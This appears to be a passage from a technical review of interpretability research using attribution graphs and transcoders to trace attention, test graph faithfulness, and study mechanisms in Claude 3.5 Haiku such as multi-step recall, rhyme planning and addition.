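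The two features have activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and the residual stream. A researcher investigates an edge by looking up the heads with the largest loadings and then reading the feature pairs behind their scores.

The drawback is that the MLP layers are nonlinear again. Attributions through them rely on gradients, which may describe only this one prompt or be impossible to interpret. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because, with the alternatives that keep transcoders, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

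The method extends easily to a crosscoder, which replaces the separate SAEs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features for QK attributions in Haiku. Each feature can contribute only to the layer it reads from and to later layers. It has a decoder vector for every layer it contributes to, and the score formula uses the vectors for the head's layer.

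*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to compute attention scores very efficiently by calculating the coefficients for all pairs of crosscoder features in advance. It also distinguishes the contribution of the average activation from what is specific to the text, which is useful because a head may favour certain tokens whatever the query is.

### What the method found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the name combined two heuristics, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, chosen for their high loadings, and left the features in place everywhere else. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers suspect that they had to change so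 many heads because others in later layers take over when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Heads also performed the preparatory step, moving "Aunt" information to the "Sally" position by matching a "first name" feature there with a feature that is active on titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Both halves of induction therefore appeared, although the heads matched categories more than exact tokens. The analysis ignored position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

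A single pair of features rarely explains attention fully. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other across the query and key sides. The cross terms are weak, so the two matches contribute independently.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the attention score came from the constant bias on the query side, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features for having to give a multiple-choice answer also added to the score, strengthening this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they report that the experiments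 validated the mechanism.

How the model recognises 1945 as correct is still only partly clear. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War II" in the question, but error nodes obscure whatever other input they receive from earlier tokens. QK attributions explain much more about how the heads find the answer marked as correct than about how the model marks it.

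Knowing which heads carried an edge can matter as much as knowing their scores. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph leads back to fairly generic features on "banana", which don't explain the difference. The head loadings explain it by showing that separate sets of heads carried the edges. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, and the answer changed to "No".

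Sometimes the tokens are misleading about why a head attends to a position. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

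### What is still hard to explain

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for looking at what a head does across a large body of text, to re-examine an answer-selection head from the multiple-choice study. None of the top examples they looked at were multiple-choice questions. The head's OV circuit always copied content from the token it attended to. Its QK circuit matched features that mark content as relevant with features for being about to produce that content, but it used different features in multiple-choice questions, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

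The head may do one general job or many separate ones that follow the same pattern. Luger and colleagues compared the features after passing them through the head's key weights. Other features for relevant content were then close to the "correct answer" feature, although they are nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head does a single job, but they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test the description on new text.

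If they are right, splitting the head into simpler parts won't make it easy to understand. A score is a bilinear form, and its rank is roughly the number of independent comparisons between query and key that go into it. That rank can be as high as the head's dimension, which is 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Luger and colleagues think units of rank two to six would be manageable, but some units may need nearly the full dimension of the head.

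Other heads clearly have several unrelated jobs, such as an early one that measures line width and also links the two tokens of a year. A neuron with several meanings writes all of them along one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell the meanings apart. A head writes in many directions, which later layers can distinguish without help, so it can have several jobs without superposition.

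The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which a single job is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that matching a layer's output equally well took two to four times as many active features when each feature was restricted to one head. This is indirect evidence of superposition, because a feature that can combine heads also has more freedom to fit the data. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real large model. The heads that detect the line boundary aren't an example, because each is interpretable by itself.

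Finally, a QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other tokens. In the invented example, suppose that another name also scores 4.3. Attention to "Sally" falls from 95% to 49%, although none of the four terms has changed. A head can use this competition to follow a priority rule, attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if not. Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed this kind of rule. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to search for important negative ones by hand. A single score can also be hard to summarise. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that it may depend on the balance of many positive and negative terms.

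### Attempts to decompose attention layers

Researchers would like to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers, and they have tried several designs:

- **Attention-output SAEs** find features in what an attention layer writes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, used them to distinguish induction heads that match long prefixes from those that match short ones. They offer no explanation of the attention patterns.
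- **Multi-token transcoders**, which Jermyn and colleagues developed, learn features that move between positions. Each feature has its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, so the patterns are again a given.
- **Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)** replaces the layer with thousands of small heads that have QK circuits of their own. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained about 32,000 for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, and allowed 128 to be active at each token.

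In all three designs, each feature writes along a single direction, so its output has rank one. This can separate the functions of a head that does several things, or capture in one feature a function spread over many heads. But a head that copies whatever token it finds needs many output directions, so these methods split it into several features. For example, He and colleagues list separate Lorsa heads for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Luger and colleagues note that such behaviours may be easier to understand as one unit.

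It isn't obvious what rank to use instead. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the heads that carried them. They expected many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for copying, but the group sizes formed a continuum.

Simplifying the QK side has been harder still. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one pairs of query and key features, they couldn't reach an acceptable error with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Performance also dropped when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of Lorsa's QK circuits, so they kept the full dimension and made groups of heads share a circuit, with 128 heads per group in Llama. This sharing makes it less certain that each head can be understood independently. Even so, Lorsa has made attention easier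 to include in graphs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia users can generate graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa heads as nodes and a list of the feature pairs that contribute to their attention.

Another approach is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention between tokens. Only 0.22% of the possible connections remained active, while the model's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. They report that dozens of attention components normally influence a single edge in an attribution graph, and that sparse attention lets researchers identify the responsible heads. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

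Other methods need no learned features. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use a single run of the original model to extract the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices into rank-one parts, which they can group into larger components. They train the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any input and still works when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. In the attention layers, the parts typically span several heads and have specific, interpretable roles. This is the most direct evidence so far that the original heads are the wrong units, but it comes from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

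## How faithful are the graphs to the model?

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, so researchers have to check how well the substitute matches the original. They can check whether the CLT's features reproduce the activity of the MLP layers, whether the features in a graph account for the output, and whether the original model uses the mechanism the graph shows. Success on one check doesn't guarantee success on the others. The evidence is weakest for the mechanism, which is what most readers of a graph want to know.

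### Do the features reproduce the model's activity?

The simplest measure is the normalized reconstruction error, which compares the size of a CLT's errors with the size of the MLP outputs it is trained to reproduce. For the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, this error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Haiku. Haiku's error was higher even though its CLT had three times as many features (30 million versus 10 million) and used more of them on an average token (235 versus 88), so the more capable model was much harder to reproduce.

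A stricter test is to run the replacement model without the error terms that make a local replacement model exact. Ameisen and colleagues did this on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's on 50% of these prompts.

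A lower reconstruction error doesn't always make a better substitute for the MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the originals. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they left out the linear map.

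### How much of the output does a graph account for?

The completeness score, which also guides pruning, gives partial credit for every influential node whose inputs come mostly from features. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens, rather than to an error node. Ameisen and colleagues list both scores for two example graphs of the 18-layer model completing a sentence about patent examiners with "telephone". The CLT graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoder graph scores 0.78 and 0.37.

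The replacement scores differ so much more because losses compound along a path. Suppose error nodes supply 20% of the input to every node. A two-step path then keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence, and a four-step path keeps 0.8⁴ = 0.41. CLT graphs have shorter paths, which raises their replacement scores even if the original model takes more steps.

Several later projects report the same two scores. Draye and colleagues give approximate values for their CLTs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a CLT whose layers share a budget of 360 active features per token. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) scores a graph of the Dallas prompt after software sorts some of its features into labeled supernodes, and compares it with a version that a person annotated.

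| Graphs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| CLT with a shared budget, 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Dallas prompt, 458 features grouped by software | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Dallas prompt, 21 features grouped by a person | 0.70 | 0.30 |

These numbers don't form a ranking, because the models and prompts differ and the last two rows count only grouped features. A CLT can also raise its replacement score by using more features. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes that score to the design's 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths through features.

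### What error nodes and inactive features hide

An average score is a poor guide to how faithful the graph for a particular prompt is. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku to write malware but scrambles the spelling and capitalization of the request, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't find out how the model recognized the request as harmful. The CLT probably does badly here because such text is rare in its training data. This weakness matters for safety research because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

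Features that are inactive on a prompt don't appear in its graph, although their inactivity may explain the output. In Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would have been active without this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the graph by hand. But with this method the researcher has to guess which comparison will be informative, and attribution graphs are attractive mainly because they don't require a guess. Another method would be to remove active features one at a time and see which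 inactive ones switch on, but Ameisen and colleagues only suggest it.

A graph can also contain edges that are accurate but serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer as it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last token, "E", follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights are probably a side effect of fitting many connections into a residual stream with few dimensions. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs increased the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. A graph for a single prompt avoids some of this interference, but it still counts interference between two active features as influence.

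### Do interventions have the predicted effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. They removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the effects in the same order. Influence along all paths predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did.

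The correlation is encouraging, but it does not reflect whether one feature strengthens or weakens another. Some of the correlation may also come from direct effects, which these interventions are almost certain to confirm when attention is frozen.

A second test on the 18-layer model compared the entire local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models and compared how their activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Errors then compounded across layers. The direction of the shift became gradually less accurate, and its size could be very wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local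 replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. These tests support what a graph shows about the next few layers much better than what it shows about a long chain of steps.

In 2026, Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger set of 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city, suppressed the supernodes for that city, state or capital, and amplified the corresponding supernodes from another state's graph. They let attention change in response. The answer changed to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. This happened for 0.7% of pairs when they used random features, with the same number taken from each layer, and for 4.2% when they used features chosen for their high influence in the graph, regardless of labels.

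The 72.8% is a best-case figure. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a strength that worked if the default amplification of 20 failed, and counted the best result. The random features got a similar search, however, so the search can't explain the difference. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. The labeled groups evidently capture something that the model uses, but a high influence score is not enough to identify the features that determine an answer. Many influential features probably represent what all the prompts have in common, such as the request for a capital.

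A sensible feature label can still be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature connects mainly to later features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the prompt asks for the code for green.

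The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A rank of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. The right feature's average rank was 0.457 when Opus saw only the text that most activated each feature. This improved to 0.355 when Opus also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Researchers who label features mainly by the text that activates them are therefore likely to make some mistakes about what those features do.

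### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem of faithfulness to the move from SAEs to transcoders, which imitate a computation. Different computations can produce the same outputs on all the training data but differ on unfamiliar data.

Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

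$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on this network normally finds the same two functions. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised this list, developing a feature that detected the whole list and produced the whole answer, even though the network processes it like any other. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active feature instead of three.

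A CLT can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a two-layer network built by hand, so that its mechanism is known. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, which detect the four ways in which a pair can differ:

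$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. So the mechanism has two steps, and the second depends on the results of the first.

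A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Four others activated on inputs for which a pair was equal. A graph built from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, even though the original network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders can't bypass the second layer, because their first-layer features can't write to it, and they recovered both steps.

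The training penalty favours the shortcut because it increases little when an active feature writes to additional layers. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 for each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger, since a single feature can never add more than 1 to the penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$), however many layers it writes to. One proposed remedy is to measure the length of each layer's vector separately and add up the results.

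Large models have too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table, so the toy network may exaggerate the problem, but there are signs of it in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software license with the word "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation, with paths leading almost directly from the tokens to the answer. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed the output from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented license that the model couldn't have memorised. This favours the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows the true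 mechanism, and some steps in the per-layer graph could also be artefacts of the transcoders.

### Why accept shorter paths?

Ameisen and colleagues knew about this risk when they chose CLTs. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT shortened the path but hid a possible interaction between features. For two example graphs of a capital-city analogy, they report an average path length of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

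They accept the trade mainly because many of the extra steps only repeat or amplify information that the model already has, and a person would have to group them by hand. Long chains are also fragile, because if the transcoder at one layer fails to capture its step, a researcher can't trace the path back any further. CLTs need more parameters per feature but fewer features, and with equal training compute they performed as well as per-layer transcoders or better, depending on the metric.

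These are good reasons when the missing steps are repetitions, but not when a later layer turns the information into something new, as in the Boolean network. The CLT graph alone can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher can build both kinds of graph for the same prompt and treat any disagreement as a reason for further experiments. Arora and colleagues avoid the choice by using gradients to trace circuits through the original MLP neurons, which requires no learned substitute.

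### Comparing responses to small changes

Olah suggests checking the mechanism more directly by comparing the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, which describe how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the absolute-value network, changing one number affects only that number's output. In a transcoder with the memorised feature, changing any of the first three numbers affects all three outputs. When Olah trained the transcoder with an added penalty for differences between the Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared.

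Shabalin and Piotrowski applied this comparison to per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer was only about 0.3. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone scored as well as the full transcoder, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. The other features were also much less likely to reappear in a second transcoder trained from a different random start.

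They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation.

A similarity of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. If a network uses superposition, its Jacobian includes side effects on every other feature that shares the same neurons, and Olah argues that a good transcoder should leave these out. A Jacobian also describes only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions. Still, the large gap between the two groups of features is hard to dismiss, so a graph is more credible if its main features match neurons or reappear in a second training run.

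### Could random networks produce similar explanations?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. In the paper's example, a probe had some success telling positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper also cites work in which SAEs found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers and circuit-discovery methods found explanations for random networks.

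A random network can preserve a lot of information about its input, so the patterns in it may be real without being evidence that the network has learned to do anything. Statistical corrections remove some false findings, but according to the paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Large networks often have several parts that can each produce the same behaviour, so even a successful intervention may not single out one explanation.

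The paper recommends repeating an analysis on randomized versions of the model and reporting how the results compare. Twenty versions are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level. For attribution graphs this would take a lot of compute, because each randomized model would probably need its own CLT. Birardi and Paulo's random-feature control takes less compute, but it only tests whether the labeled groups matter more than other features of the same trained model.

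The paper exempts exploratory, hypothesis-generating work from this criticism, and Ameisen and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses that need testing. Researchers who offer a graph as the explanation of a behaviour also have to rule out other explanations that would account for the same output and the same effects of interventions.

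## What decision steps have the graphs revealed?

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to look for intermediate variables in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model computes on the way to an answer and which may not appear in the prompt or the output. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so that those results couldn't influence the labels. They gave the most weight to changes in the model's output. Their studies of factual recall, rhyme and unfamiliar names, and a study of addition by Ameisen and colleagues, give examples of explanations based on intermediate variables.

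### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with a "say a capital" group to activate "say Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features.

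When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce the capital of California. They tried the same swap with other places, and some that were not U.S. states needed a stronger activation for it to work. None of these experiments measures how much the normal answer depends on each route.

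### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The second prompt gives the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

The graphs show that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it does much of the planning on the newline token, before the second line begins. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

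To test this, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature from another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline token. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" there, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

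The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose a different transition that suited "habit". This is the stronger evidence of planning, because a model could store a likely final word without using it to write the rest of the line.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some planned words.

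### Deciding whether to answer

If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, Haiku continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The chat version of Haiku must therefore have some mechanism that stops it from guessing.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let Haiku answer "Basketball".

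When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make Haiku decline. Most interventions also had to be very strong to have an effect, which is another sign that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

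The same variables help explain an error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features are weakly active on this prompt, and suppressing them enough makes Haiku decline to answer. Apparently, these features activate because the name is familiar, and they lead Haiku to answer. None of them is active for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, and Haiku replies that it can't name a paper.

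### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can check what each feature does much more thoroughly in arithmetic, because they can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted which prompts activated each feature at the equals sign. Features that depend on the sum appear as diagonal lines, and those that depend on last digits appear as grids.

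For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit:

| Path | Properties of the two numbers | Lookup feature | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | near 36, near 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | ends in 5 |

The size path is a simplification of two paths, one with low precision and one with moderate precision. The size and the last digit determine the answer only together. Many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. The size and last-digit paths jointly activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and they also promote the output "95" directly.

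The lookup features work like entries in a table of one-digit sums. A person might expect the model to do without them and have the "sum ends in 5" feature read the two digits directly, but a simple argument shows that a single feature can't do this. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second. Before the threshold, its input for the numbers $x$ and $y$ is

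$$h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

where $u$ and $v$ can be any functions and $c$ is a constant. For any other pair $z$ and $w$, it follows that

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both pairs on the left, each of those inputs exceeds the threshold. The two inputs on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed it too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Take a feature that is meant to detect sums equal to 5. It has to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, and so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which are equal to 4 and 6.

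A lookup feature avoids this problem because it detects a combination of inputs rather than a sum. Suppose a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 each contribute 1 to its input, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active for 36+59 and 16+29. It should also be active for 36+29 and 16+59, which swap the second numbers but keep the same final digits. A later feature for "sum ends in 5" can collect the outputs of several lookup features, such as those for 6+9 and 7+8.

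The constraint shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that it has to be a lookup table. It also depends on the contributions of the two numbers adding together. They do in the graph, where attention and normalization are frozen, but in the original model both can change with the numbers.

### Do the paths work separately?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by multiplying the activations of one group of features at a time by −1. When they suppressed the last-digit features for either number, the lookup feature for 6+9 and the "sum ends in 5" feature weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's approximate size weakened the size path and left the last-digit path unchanged. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely independent.

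When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, and when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 both times, as the graph predicts if the size path is intact, but the graph doesn't explain the last digit Haiku gives when its usual calculation breaks down. Haiku may have got the 8 in 98 by using the remaining 9 twice, since 9+9 is 18. But that match may be a coincidence, because using the 6 twice in the other case would give 92, not 91, since 6+6 is 12.

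Two other interventions had less specific effects. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6+9 spread the model's probability over answers in a range of about five, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider range.

A graph for one sum doesn't show whether the model adds other numbers in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore looked at the fixed weights between all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition problems. Most of the connections made sense and followed the same pattern, from features for each number through lookup features to features for the sum. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and the weights show how such heuristics build on each other. The weights don't directly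 show a general rule for adding any two numbers, or the helix along which models may represent numbers.

Even in arithmetic, the researchers mislabeled features when they relied on ordinary text alone. They labeled a 6+9 lookup feature as one for sums ending in 5, because such a sum usually followed. They could correct this only with the plots of all 10,000 problems. No such complete set of examples exists for a feature like "unfamiliar name", so its label is much less certain.

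### The same step in other calculations

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The graph for its answer contained the same lookup and sum features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

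The researchers also found the lookup feature for 6+9 active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku predicts the year 1995. It has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The graph contains five features from the arithmetic problem, along with features for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the lookup table implies.

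The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and was likely to last 38 or 39 minutes. The graphs don't show how Haiku recognises that a citation or a table requires addition.

Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer, as when Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4+5 promote the output "9" directly, but they also feed into features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the multiplication route, so the same calculation can have different effects in different contexts.

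### How typical are these cases?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to make precise. They call the successes they published a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They offer these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim to show how common those mechanisms are. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

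A quarter is still a useful rate if each attempt is quick. The researchers report that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, although the experiments that follow can take longer. The rate is weak evidence of what would happen with prompts that someone else chose.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) describes a pipeline, meant to reduce the manual work, in which a language model labels and groups the features. The paper also includes a first attempt at searching automatically for interesting graphs. It tests the pipeline on one model, with 15 reference graphs. The grouping does not use the layer and position of each feature or the connections between features, all of which a person would normally consider.

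### Do open models take the same steps?

According to the joint review by several laboratories, error nodes often kept researchers from tracing the important steps in replications on open models. But Gemma-2 2B's two-step recall of state capitals looks similar to Haiku's, although Gemma is much smaller. Planning seems to vary more between models.

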